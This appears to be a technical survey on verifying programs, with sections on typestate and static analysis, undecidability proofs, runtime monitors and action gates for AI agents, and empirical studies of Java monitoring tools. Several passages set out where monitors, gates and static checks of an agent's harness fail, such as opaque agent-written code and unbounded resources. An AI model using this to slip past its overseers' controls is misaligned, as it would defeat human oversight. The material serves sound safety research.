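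### Following the state of each object

The approval rule is mainly about what happens to each record. *Typestate analysis* handles such rules by giving each object a small state machine and following it through the code. A record starts as unapproved, becomes approved when someone approves it, and becomes deleted if it is deleted after that. Deleting an unapproved record leads to an error state, and so does editing a deleted one. The analysis tries to prove that no record can ever reach the error state. This is similar to the previous section's monitor for one record, except that the analysis has to consider every path.

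The main difficulty is *aliasing*, where two names refer to the same object:

```
b = a
approve a
delete b
```

If the analysis stores a separate state for each name, it still records `b` as unapproved at the deletion and raises a false alarm. If the program instead deletes `a` and then edits `b`, the analysis misses a real violation. As *Roles Are Really Great!* points out, the analysis has to update the state of every alias whenever the object's state changes.

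The analysis often can't determine whether `a` and `b` are the same record. After `approve a`, it must treat `b` as "unapproved or approved", and deleting `b` triggers a warning. This is a *weak update*, because the new state joins the old one instead of replacing it. Weak updates can happen even with only one name. Analyses commonly use one abstract object for everything that a line of code creates. If that line is in a loop that creates five records, approving one of them leaves the abstract object "unapproved or approved".

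In *Effective Typestate Verification in the Presence of Aliasing*, Fink, Yahav and colleagues measured how much better alias handling helps. They checked 17 Java programs against eleven rules, such as not using a network socket before connecting it. The programs contained 4,878 statements where a violation could occur. A very fast check that ignored the order of calls verified 30% of these statements, because a program that never closes a file, for example, can't read from a closed one. Following the order of calls with weak updates raised the figure to 68%. Adding a check for abstract objects that stand for only one real object raised it to 72%. The full method, which also tracks the names that definitely refer to an object and those that definitely don't, verified 93%.

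That left 365 warnings. Fink and colleagues chose mature programs and assumed that all the warnings were false alarms, although they inspected only some of them by hand. The way one program stored a single output stream caused 241 of the warnings. Another 53 concerned two kinds of list, and most of these seem to come from a problem with the rules, which better alias handling can't fix. Programs often checked that a list's size was above zero before using it, which is legal, but the rules didn't recognise this check.

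Aliasing is much less of a problem for some properties. Kellogg, Shadab and colleagues (2022) describe *accumulation analysis*, which only records which operations have definitely happened to an object. Approve-before-delete fits this pattern as long as nobody can withdraw an approval. If the analysis misses an alias, it may fail to record an approval and raise a false alarm, but it won't overlook a violation. It is therefore sound without alias information, and it often needs a tenth of the computation of typestate analysis or less. It can't enforce the rule against editing a deleted record, because that requires proving that the record has *not* been deleted.

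Language designers can also restrict aliasing through *linear typing*, which allows only one name to refer to an object at a time. Jakobsen, Ravier and Dardha consider this too restrictive for real software in *Papaya* (2021). Their system allows any number of aliases, but it must follow objects through the whole program instead of checking one part at a time.

### Deductive verification and model checking

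*Deductive verification* leaves the hardest step to the user, who writes a formal specification of what each function requires and guarantees, and an *invariant* for each loop. An invariant is a statement that holds every time the program is about to test the loop condition. The tool works backwards from the desired result and produces formulas for a theorem prover. For the counting loop, the user could supply the invariant $0\le i\le 100$. The prover then has to show that it holds when $i=0$, that it still holds after an addition if $i<100$, and that together with $i\ge 100$ it implies $i=100$. A completed proof covers all runs, provided the specification is right, but showing that the loop ends takes a separate argument. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the program may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the prover may need more help. In lecture slides, Miné calls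 writing such annotations by hand impractical for large programs.

*Model checking* explores every reachable state of a finite model of the system. The user provides a property, typically in a temporal logic such as LTL, and often has to build the model by hand. The verdict is exact for the model, and it can cover properties such as "every request is eventually answered", on which a monitor never reaches a verdict. But the model may not match the system. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* gives the example of a model that is correct for safety properties but wrong for liveness properties. The number of states can also explode as the system grows. *Bounded* model checkers work directly on the code and limit how far they follow each run. If the limit is 50 trips around the counting loop, the tool never reaches the deletion, so a pass gives no information about the deletion.

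### Why practical tools give up soundness

By Rice's theorem, no automatic tool can decide every interesting property of every program. Cousot describes three possible compromises: a tool can sometimes run forever, miss violations or raise false alarms. In theory, static analysis takes the third option, but most practical tools also miss some violations.

When a practical static analysis is unsound, the usual reason is a small number of language features that are hard to analyze. Suppose a program executes `eval(s)`, which runs the text in `s` as code, and the analysis can't determine what that text is. A sound analysis would have to assume that this line could change any variable and any record. It would then lose almost everything it had established and have to treat every later deletion as a possible violation. *In Defense of Soundiness* explains that this also slows the analysis, because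 it has to process much larger sets of possibilities. Practical tools therefore often treat such an `eval` as if it did nothing.

The manifesto introduces the word *soundy* for tools that treat most of a language soundly but deliberately leave out a few features that experts know about. This compromise is reasonable for finding bugs, since finding twenty real bugs helps a developer even if the tool misses a twenty-first. It is much less reasonable when a pass is treated as a guarantee. The manifesto acknowledges that the omitted features are nearly everywhere, and that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely. It calls for researchers to state what their tools leave out and to measure how much these omissions matter for the programs they analyse.

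Fink and colleagues aim for sound verification, but their typestate tool doesn't cover programs with several threads. They also assume that when a Java program creates an object from a class name determined only during the run, it will convert the object to a declared type before using it. The 93% figure depends on this assumption, which they acknowledge is unsound but believe is accurate for the vast majority of cases.

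Another option is to keep soundness and analyse fewer kinds of programs. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013) cites Astrée, a specialised analyser designed to produce no false alarms. Cousot reports that industry has used tools with very few or no false alarms for specific families of programs and properties. The unsoundness that Smaragdakis describes arises in full programming languages, whereas soundness proofs usually cover only a limited language without the most dynamic features.

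### What a verdict assumes

Even a sound analysis proves its result only for a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. The multiplication example assumed that `x` is between −3 and 3. If that limit comes from a web form, the verdict depends on the form enforcing it. Without that limit, `x` could be 50,000. In Java, squaring 50,000 as a 32-bit integer gives −1,794,967,296, because the true result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program would then skip the approval and delete the record. An analysis that uses ideal integers would miss this, even if it handled squares precisely.

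The analysis also has to make assumptions about code it can't read. The approval function may send a request to a remote database. If the request fails and the function still returns normally, the program can delete an unapproved record even though the analysis has verified the order of the calls. Another program with access to the same database could also delete the record directly. Developers often write simplified models of what each library function does. Fink and colleagues used many such models for Java's standard libraries and left some system libraries out of the analysis because those libraries generally don't affect the properties being checked. An error in a model can cause a correctly implemented analysis to miss a violation.

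Code that arrives during the run is the hardest case. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis (2018), in *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, use the term *opaque code* for code or language features whose behavior the analysis can't determine. Their example is a Java program that uses a piece of text to choose which method to call. If the text comes from a settings file, someone could change an approval to a deletion by editing the file, without changing the code.

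Checking new code as it arrives helps only if the check establishes what the rest of the system needs. In *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues studied systems that run user-written extensions in Rust, a language whose compiler statically checks how programs use memory. These systems rely on Rust's guarantees to keep extensions from interfering with everything else. Tiffany and colleagues showed that extensions that might count as "safe" could still corrupt the core of RedLeaf, an experimental operating system.

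When an AI agent writes and runs its own code, most of what it does is opaque to static analysis of its harness. An analysis that treats this code as doing nothing will pass the harness even if the agent can delete any record it has access to.

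## What has been proved about the limits of each

Better engineering would remove many of the misses and false alarms that tools produce today, but some would remain even with unlimited time and memory. The proofs of this go back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Several researchers now use them to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, but the proofs often don't support so strong a claim.

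### No procedure clears exactly the safe programs

The oldest result concerns a simple question: will a given program ever stop on a given input? Suppose a procedure `halts(p, x)` always answered this correctly after a finite time. Someone could then write the following program, which takes the text of a program `p` as its input:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
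        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` reports that the run stops, and it stops if `halts` reports that the run never stops. The report is wrong in both cases, so `halts` can't exist. Computer scientists call this the *halting problem*.

The approve-before-delete rule inherits the difficulty. Take any program `M` and any input `w`, and write:

```
simulate M on w
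delete r
```

The simulation is internal, so nothing `M` does can approve or delete a real record. The new program breaks the rule if it reaches its second line, and it reaches that line exactly when `M` stops on `w`. A procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

It is also impossible to build a weaker procedure that eventually clears every safe program and never clears an unsafe one, even if it may run forever on the unsafe ones. If such a procedure existed, we could run it on the two-line program while running `M` on `w`. If `M` stops, we will see it stop. If `M` never stops, the two-line program is safe and the procedure eventually clears it. One of these must happen, so we could always answer the halting question by waiting, which is known to be impossible.

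A sound static analysis avoids the contradiction because it fails to verify some safe programs. Its developers can keep improving it to verify more of them, but no sound analysis for a full programming language can verify every safe program.

### Rice's theorem and the single program

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If some computable functions have a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

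The proof is almost the same as before. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) Let `q` be a program that has the property. We can then build a program that first simulates `M` on `w` and then behaves like `q`. This new program has the property exactly when `M` stops on `w`.

The theorem only covers behaviour, so a tool can still easily decide some facts about a program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita's example). Some of these facts are useful for safety. If a program's text contains no way to delete anything, the program can't delete an unapproved record. Checking for this is fast and sound, but it rejects every program that deletes only approved records.

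Rice's theorem also rules out only a general procedure, so a proof about one given program is still possible. For example, the interval analysis proved in a few steps that the counting loop always approves its record. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for any limit on program length, there is a finite table with the correct verdict on every program up to that length. But no algorithm can produce this table for every limit.

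Proving that one particular program is safe can still be extremely hard. Pérez-Acle gives a short example, here with a deletion as the forbidden operation:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete r
```

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4\times 10^{18}$, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so proving the program safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden operation. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001.

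### What finite evidence can confirm

In a preprint, Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can establish about programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden ones. Each entry needs a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that performs a forbidden operation, the certificate could be the number of the step at which it does so, because the gatekeeper can run the program to that step and check.

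A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and never confirms one outside it. Pérez-Acle proves that a list with checkable certificates can describe exactly the confirmable sets, and then examines three requirements:

| Requirement | Are the violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never perform the forbidden operation | yes | no |
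| Confidentiality: publish the same sequence for both values of a secret | no | no |
| Response: eventually answer every input | no | no |

A "no" means that no procedure works for every program. Many individual programs still have certificates.

The first row matches what a monitor can report about a safety property. A monitor that also reads the code still can't confirm compliance, by the halting argument.

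Leaks are not confirmable. Two runs that publish different values in the same position do prove a leak, but if one run has published a 0 and the other has published nothing, the second may just be slow, and there may be no leak. The proof uses a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates `M` on `w` first and then publishes 0. The program leaks the secret exactly when `M` never stops. Compliance isn't confirmable either, since two outputs that agree so far may differ later.

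For the response requirement, a program that has answered a thousand inputs may fail on the next one. For example, a program could simulate `M` for $n$ steps on input $n$, then loop forever if `M` has stopped and answer 0 otherwise. This program answers every input if and only if `M` never stops. Violations are no easier to confirm, because this is a liveness requirement and a missing answer may still come.

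All three rows follow from a general theorem about requirements on visible behaviour. Such a requirement has confirmable compliance exactly when an algorithm can list finite records of events such that a program complies if and only if it produces at least one of them. This resembles monitorability, but it concerns a whole program over all its inputs rather than a single run.

Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements that describe something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit function on input 0. Such requirements are easier to certify, but they are often weaker than what whoever wrote the rule wants. For example, a program can call the audit function and then delete every record in the database.

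For any sound list of safe programs, Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that isn't on it. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the list certified the program, the program would be unsafe and the list would be wrong. A sound list therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program never performs the forbidden operation. The program is only slightly longer than the list's checking code. Adding it to the list by hand still leaves the list incomplete, because the same method produces another program for the extended list.

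### Time limits make the question decidable but not fast

Real systems usually stop a program after some time. If only the first $T$ steps matter, the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for $T$ steps and see whether it performs the forbidden operation. This makes all three requirements decidable, provided the response requirement covers only a fixed number of inputs.

Pérez-Acle proves that reading a program's code can't always be a faster way than running it to find out whether it performs a forbidden operation within a time limit. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers "safe" early enough, the program performs the forbidden operation within the limit. If it answers "unsafe", the program does nothing. A checker that is always right must therefore run for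 about the whole time limit on this program, up to a constant factor on an ordinary machine model.

In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the simulation for only half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

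These errors are not equally serious. If a checker answers "unsafe" about such a program, the program then does nothing, so the answer is a false alarm. A static analysis can raise false alarms and still be sound, so the theorem limits its precision without weakening its guarantee. As Pérez-Acle puts it, static analysis gains speed only by giving no verdict on some programs.

The same theorem shows why the finite memory of real computers helps so little. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so after that many steps it has either performed the forbidden operation or started to repeat itself. A checker can therefore decide every safety question about the program, but in the worst case it needs on the order of $2^m$ steps. One kilobyte of memory gives $2^{8192}$ states.

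### A list between "must admit" and "may admit"

A gatekeeper usually doesn't need a correct verdict on every program. Let $P$ be the set of programs it may admit, $O$ the programs it must admit, and $A$ the programs it does admit. The gatekeeper has done its job if

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every program in $O$ and none outside $P$ exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. This changes what people should ask for, because requiring the gatekeeper to admit every safe program sets $O=P$ and runs into the halting problem again, while someone who needs only certain kinds of programs can often find a suitable $A$.

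For the record system, $O$ could be the set of programs that delete records only through one library function, which checks for approval first. A tool can recognise these programs from their text if the language has no other way to delete records. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small extensions into the Linux kernel, similarly accepts only the extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are safe.

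The share of safe models that a list rejects depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle classified every possible model with three, four and five states, then applied the simplest rule, which admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. These models are small enough to classify exactly, so the rejections of safe models are due to the crudeness of the rule, not to undecidability.

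### How often random programs cause trouble

The proofs show that troublesome programs exist, but not how common they are. To estimate this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions each, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the forbidden operation had not occurred by then.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test missed |
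|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | two programs of any length |
| 128 or more | none |

Random programs rarely delay their violations, but a program written to defeat a fixed test can always outlast it by counting down from a large enough number before it performs the forbidden operation.

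The 128-step figure doesn't apply to real software. The random programs had three registers and constants no larger than 7, so few could count for long. An ordinary program that deletes old records at the end of the month may run for billions of steps before doing so, even if nobody is trying to deceive a checker. Pérez-Acle also left out programs whose correct label was unknown because they had neither finished nor shown a recognisable pattern. Any program with a very late violation would probably be among them.

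For confidentiality, longer tests did not remove all the errors. The share of compliant programs that the test wrongly rejected stopped falling at 64 steps and stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that each program published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, one sequence was longer than the other, so the test reported a leak.

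### What a monitor can enforce

Blocking a forbidden action at runtime is easier than predicting, before the program runs, whether it will happen. A monitor can let the Goldbach program run and block the deletion if the program attempts it, which requires no number theory. The next question is which requirements a monitor can enforce this way.

In a classic result, Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors that watch one run and stop it before it would break the rule can enforce only safety properties. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, such a monitor must get control at every relevant event, be safe from tampering by the program, and base a rejection only on the run so far.

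Suppose a run violates the rule, but every finite beginning of it is also the beginning of some acceptable run. Wherever the monitor stops this run, it would also stop an acceptable one, and if it never stops the run, it allows the violation. A monitor can therefore avoid both errors only if every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

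Basin et al. (2012) summarise Schneider's result with two conditions. One is that the sequence of actions in a run is enough to determine whether the run complies. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality requirement fails this condition because it compares two runs. A monitor that observes only one run can't determine what the program would have published if the secret had been different.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable, because the monitor has to compute its decisions. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), as reported by Pérez-Acle, classified the methods by computability. They found that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, while execution monitors can enforce at most the policies whose violations are confirmable. No analysis can decide for every program whether it follows approve-before-delete, as the two-line program above shows. A monitor can still enforce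 the rule on every program, because violations of the rule are confirmable.

Schneider's monitors can only stop the program. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress single actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can hold an action back and perform it later, when it has seen more of the run. These abilities let it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

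### Why a gate can't ensure that every payment is confirmed

Many of an agent's actions are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what a gate can enforce if it has to decide before each such action takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. It has to meet two conditions:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the policy.
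- If everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing.

Ray calls the second condition *transparency*. Without it, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success. Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions exactly if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which finite sequences of actions are still acceptable. (The policy must also allow at least one run.)

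The requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows what this excludes. Suppose the agent proposes a payment as its first action.

1. If the gate blocks the payment, consider an agent that would have sent the confirmation next. Its actions complied with the requirement, so the gate has broken transparency.
2. If the gate allows the payment, consider an agent that never sends a confirmation. The payment has gone out, and the gate can't take it back.
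3. The gate has the same information about both agents when it decides, so it has to treat them in the same way. It fails with one of them.

Substituting another action doesn't help, because a different action breaks transparency and an equivalent payment leads back to step 2. Ray extends the argument to gates that decide at random.

An edit automaton can enforce the requirement by holding the payment until the agent sends the confirmation and then performing both, so no payment goes out without a confirmation. But this works only if the payment can wait. An agent normally needs the result of one tool call before it makes the next, and if the confirmation has to include the transaction number, the agent can't send it until the payment has gone through.

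The easiest solution is often to change the rule. "Never pay before someone has confirmed the payment" is a safety property of the same form as approve-before-delete, and a gate can enforce it. A deadline is less useful for enforcement than for monitoring. "Every payment is confirmed within an hour" is also a safety property, but a gate can't stop the hour from passing. Ray's theorem applies to events the gate can refuse. Ray credits Basin and colleagues with separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

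The theorem also assumes that the gate always has correct answers to the questions in the policy. This is realistic for a daily limit on payments to one recipient. To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to strangers, the gate needs something like a model judge, which makes mistakes. Ray treats that case separately.

Questions about the policy itself can also be undecidable. Before using a set of rules, someone may want to check that it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no tool can check this for every set of rules if the policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, because such counters can imitate any program and the question becomes the halting problem. Ray also describes a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The check is decidable for this language, though it may take a long time.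 The language can still express spending limits and the rule "send nothing after the user revokes access".

### From programs to AI systems

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to apply these results to AI. According to Pérez-Acle, whose safety proof follows theirs, they reduced the halting problem to deciding whether a program will perform a harmful action. The construction is essentially the two-line program, with the harmful action in place of the deletion.

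The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies to any software that can run arbitrary programs, and people contain such software every day with permissions, sandboxes and gates. The proof rules out perfect prediction, but a gate that blocks unapproved deletions doesn't need to predict anything. Harm is harder to block than deletion because it isn't an event that appears in a trace. A gate that has to work out whether an action will eventually cause harm does need to predict. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes the result by Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable during a run whether an action will cause harm.

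Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed to avoid the problem by building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. According to Gumbau Mezquita, their position is that a machine that always halts and handles only finitely many inputs can in principle be checked exhaustively. Pérez-Acle shows that guaranteed halting isn't enough when there are infinitely many inputs, because a program can halt on every input while its outputs, taken together, encode the halting problem.

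Gumbau Mezquita objects on two grounds that the proposal doesn't work even for finite systems. First, checking one fixed finite system can be intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. Second, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no procedure can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

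The first part is a serious practical objection, and it is consistent with Pérez-Acle's $2^m$ bound. The second doesn't concern most developers, because a company that runs a system on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee about all possible hardware. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself could end up in any configuration. But on a machine with a fixed amount of memory, a program that rewrites itself still has only the same $2^m$ possible states, so an exhaustive check would cover the rewriting too. The reply is stronger for an agent that can rent more computers, since its memory then has no fixed limit.

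Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. This is Rice's theorem applied to the update, and under the stated conditions the proof seems right. The paper then concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which doesn't follow. Let the property be "answers every input", and suppose the update depends on the system's answer to input 0:

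- If the answer is 0, the next version answers 1 to everything.
- If the answer is 1, the next version answers 0 to everything.
- Otherwise, the next version never answers anything.

This update rule meets the theorem's conditions. It ruins some good systems, such as one that answers 2 to everything, and it doesn't repair a system that never answers. But a system that starts by answering 0 to everything will alternate between 0 and 1 forever, so it always answers even though its behaviour never stops changing. As with Rice's theorem, the lack of a general procedure doesn't rule out a proof about one system.

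Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, acknowledges that the hardness results are about the worst case and don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He also reports Agarwal's (2026) finding that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. The NP-hardness result is probably more relevant to a single step of a language model, because such a step always finishes. But the harness can repeat steps without a fixed limit and store intermediate results in files, so the undecidability result may apply to the whole agent.

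Pérez-Acle suggests checking three conditions to decide whether the impossibility theorems apply to a given system: the agent submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time; the rule concerns what the programs visibly do; and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. If all three hold, exact lists are impossible. A coding agent whose scripts stop after ten minutes fails the first condition, so reaching an exact verdict on each script takes about as much work as running it in a sandbox.

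McCann's *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a programming language designed to avoid this problem. A program in the language can compute anything but can't act on the outside world. It can only produce an *intent*, a finite piece of data such as "refund 40 dollars to customer 12". A separate runtime checks each intent against the policy and carries out the permitted ones. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check, because the policy concerns a finite piece of data and not the behaviour of a program. McCann acknowledges that such checks are trivially decidable. The difficult part is ensuring that the program has no other way to act.

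A gate can compare a refund of 40 dollars with a limit, but an intent such as "run this script" contains a program. The gate can check the script's text or restrict what the script can access. If the policy depends on what the script will do, the halting problem applies again.

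## Studies of both approaches on ordinary software

The proofs show that some misses and false alarms are unavoidable, but not how common they are in practice. Researchers have measured this by running monitors and static analysers on existing software, mostly in Java and C. Both kinds of tool found real bugs. But the monitors, which are supposed to be exact, raised mostly false alarms, and the static analysers missed a large share of known bugs.

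### Monitoring the tests of 200 Java projects

In *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues ran tests on 200 popular Java projects from GitHub while a tool called JavaMOP checked for violations of 199 rules about the correct use of Java's standard library. An earlier team had written 182 of the rules by hand, formalising sentences in the library's documentation that contain words such as "must" or "should". Software had inferred the other 17 from patterns in recorded traces. The projects' developers had written 18,065 of the tests, and Legunsen and colleagues generated about 2.1 million more automatically.

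A monitor can find a bug even when every test passes, because tests normally check only the result. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, give the example of a function that adds up a list of numbers. Several threads may share the list, so the documentation requires a thread to hold the list's lock while going through it. The function takes the lock but releases it before reading the numbers. The tests add 1, 2 and 3, get 6 and pass, because no other thread interferes. The monitor still reports a violation, since the trace contains reads without the lock. In real use, a second thread might change the list during those reads.

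Legunsen and colleagues examined the violations of 42 of the handwritten rules. The developers' tests had violated these rules 299,753 times, but at only 533 places in the code. The generated tests added 119 places. Two reviewers independently classified most of the 652 distinct violations as bugs or false alarms. If they still disagreed after discussion, the violation counted as a bug. The team then sent fixes to the projects' developers. All this took more than 1,200 hours.

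Of the 652 violations, 110 were bugs and 530 were false alarms, and the team could not classify the other 12. The false-alarm rate among the classified violations was 83%. The rules from the pattern-searching software did worse, with four bugs and 186 false alarms in a sample of 200 violations. Removing duplicates from the 114 bugs left 97, two of which developers had already fixed. Legunsen and colleagues submitted fixes for the other 95, and by the time of publication developers had accepted 74 and rejected three.

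The actual false-alarm rate for the handwritten rules was probably above 83%, because Legunsen and colleagues didn't inspect 21 other rules that produced about 4,700 violations. They skipped these rules mostly because they were faulty or seemed unlikely to reveal bugs. An accepted fix also doesn't always mean there was a bug. The developers of joda-time, a widely used date library, accepted 40 fixes, but wrote of one that they weren't convinced it was necessary and that it would "cause no harm".

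### How an exact monitor raises false alarms

In nearly all of the false alarms, the run did break the rule as written, but nothing was wrong with the program. The problem was in the rule, as the results for individual rules show:

| What the rule forbids | Bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Going through a shared collection without holding its lock | 19 | 3 |
| Converting empty or missing text to a long integer | 14 | 8 |
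| Reading a byte buffer before flushing the stream that writes to it | 55 | 68 |
| Fetching the next element without first checking that there is one | 4 | 150 |
| 31 other rules | 0 | 280 |

The same tool was right in 19 of 22 cases for the first rule and in 4 of 154 for the fourth, so the difference is very unlikely to come from the monitoring method. Only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules revealed any bugs, and 119 were never violated.

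The fourth rule is the one about lists that Daian and colleagues used to demonstrate their monitor. According to Legunsen and colleagues, it is also the standard example in research papers on the subject. The rule allows for only one way of checking that another element exists, but programmers often know that one does for other reasons, such as having just added an element or checked that the list isn't empty. Fink and colleagues' static analysis raised false alarms for the same reason, so switching from a monitor to static analysis doesn't help if the rule is wrong.

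Another rule forbids modifying a map (a table of keys and values) while looping through it. Adding a new key during the loop makes Java raise an error, but replacing the value of an existing key is legal. The rule treats both as violations, and all nine reports that Legunsen and colleagues inspected were false alarms. They asked other JavaMOP developers why anyone would monitor this rule, and the developers replied that users can either put more effort into a precise rule or write a simple one and sort out the false alarms by hand.

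About a fifth of the false alarms came from two rules against closing an output stream when closing it has no effect. The programmer may have misunderstood something in these cases, but the code works. Calling these reports false alarms is partly a matter of judgement, and a stricter reviewer could have counted some of them as real problems, giving a false alarm rate below 83%.

A correct rule can also produce false alarms if its events are defined incorrectly. One project rejected a fix because its code already flushed the stream. The code did this through a more general Java type than the one named in the rule's event definitions, so the monitor never received the "flush" event and treated correct code as a violation, as it does when events are lost.

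### Code that the tests never run

These results are little help in estimating how many violations the monitors missed, because nobody knows how many the 200 projects contain. Some are certainly in code that no test runs, where a monitor observes no events and couldn't reveal a bug even with a perfect rule. In the larger sample that Guan and Legunsen studied later, the tests ran an average of 54% of a project's statements and 46% of its branches.

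Adding automatically generated tests helped only a little in the 2016 study. All 18 bugs these tests revealed were missing checks for invalid input, and generating tests for five minutes instead of one made little difference to the number of new violations. The generator also couldn't produce usable tests for some projects.

### What monitoring costs

In the 2016 study, tests took about 4.3 times as long on average when JavaMOP monitored all 182 handwritten rules. This sounds worse than it was, because the tests were short and the average delay was 12.48 seconds. Guan and Legunsen repeated the measurement on 1,544 projects with 160 rules from the same earlier work:

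| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Test time without monitoring | 8.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Extra time with monitoring | 249.1 s | 18.9 s |
| Time with monitoring, as a multiple of time without | 23.6 | 7.9 |

A few outlier projects raise the means. In one, tests that normally took 47 seconds ran more than a day longer with the monitor.

Guan and Legunsen conclude that 41% of the projects could use monitoring during testing right away, because it adds no more than 12.48 seconds on those projects. But this limit is the average delay from the 2016 study, which the researchers had considered acceptable. Developers who run their tests after every small change may well be less patient. The sample also leaves out many difficult cases, because JavaMOP failed or recorded no events on 2,001 of the 3,674 projects that otherwise qualified.

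Across the projects, JavaMOP spent 60.5% of the total time inserting its instrumentation, which by default it does each time the program loads a class. Handling events and monitors took 15.5%, and waiting for locks took 9.3%. In the slowest few percent of projects, however, monitoring took up most of the time, and one project spent a day on a single rule.

Much of the checking was also repetitive. Guan and Legunsen collected 3.4 billion traces, each covering the objects that one small monitor follows, and only 0.13% of them were distinct. If a program repeats the same steps at the same lines of code, checking the same rule again can't reveal a new bug. This applies only to testing, because a gate that protects a database has to stop every unapproved deletion, including repeats.

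One way to save time during tests is to insert the instrumentation before they start. Guan and Legunsen tried this in 1,532 projects. It worked in 1,279 of them and reduced the overhead during the tests by a factor of eight on average. They also divided the projects into ten groups by original overhead. With this change, monitored tests in nine of the groups took at most 2.2 times as long as unmonitored ones. These figures exclude the time needed to insert the instrumentation, which is slow, especially for libraries.

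In *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring*, Kim, Dutta and Legunsen try to avoid repeated checks by monitoring selectively. One rule concerns threads that share Java's random-number function, and monitoring it can produce 260 million events that all lead to the same check. This line of work makes monitoring faster, but it doesn't correct the rules. In 2016, Legunsen and colleagues recommended that researchers pay more attention to whether rules find bugs, because this matters more to developers than speed.

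### Static analysers on bugs that people already knew about

Researchers can measure how many bugs an analyser misses by running it on programs with known bugs and counting how many of those bugs it reports. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel did this with three widely used Java analysers and 594 bugs from 15 projects. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), the analysers missed 95.5% of the bugs, so they found about 27.

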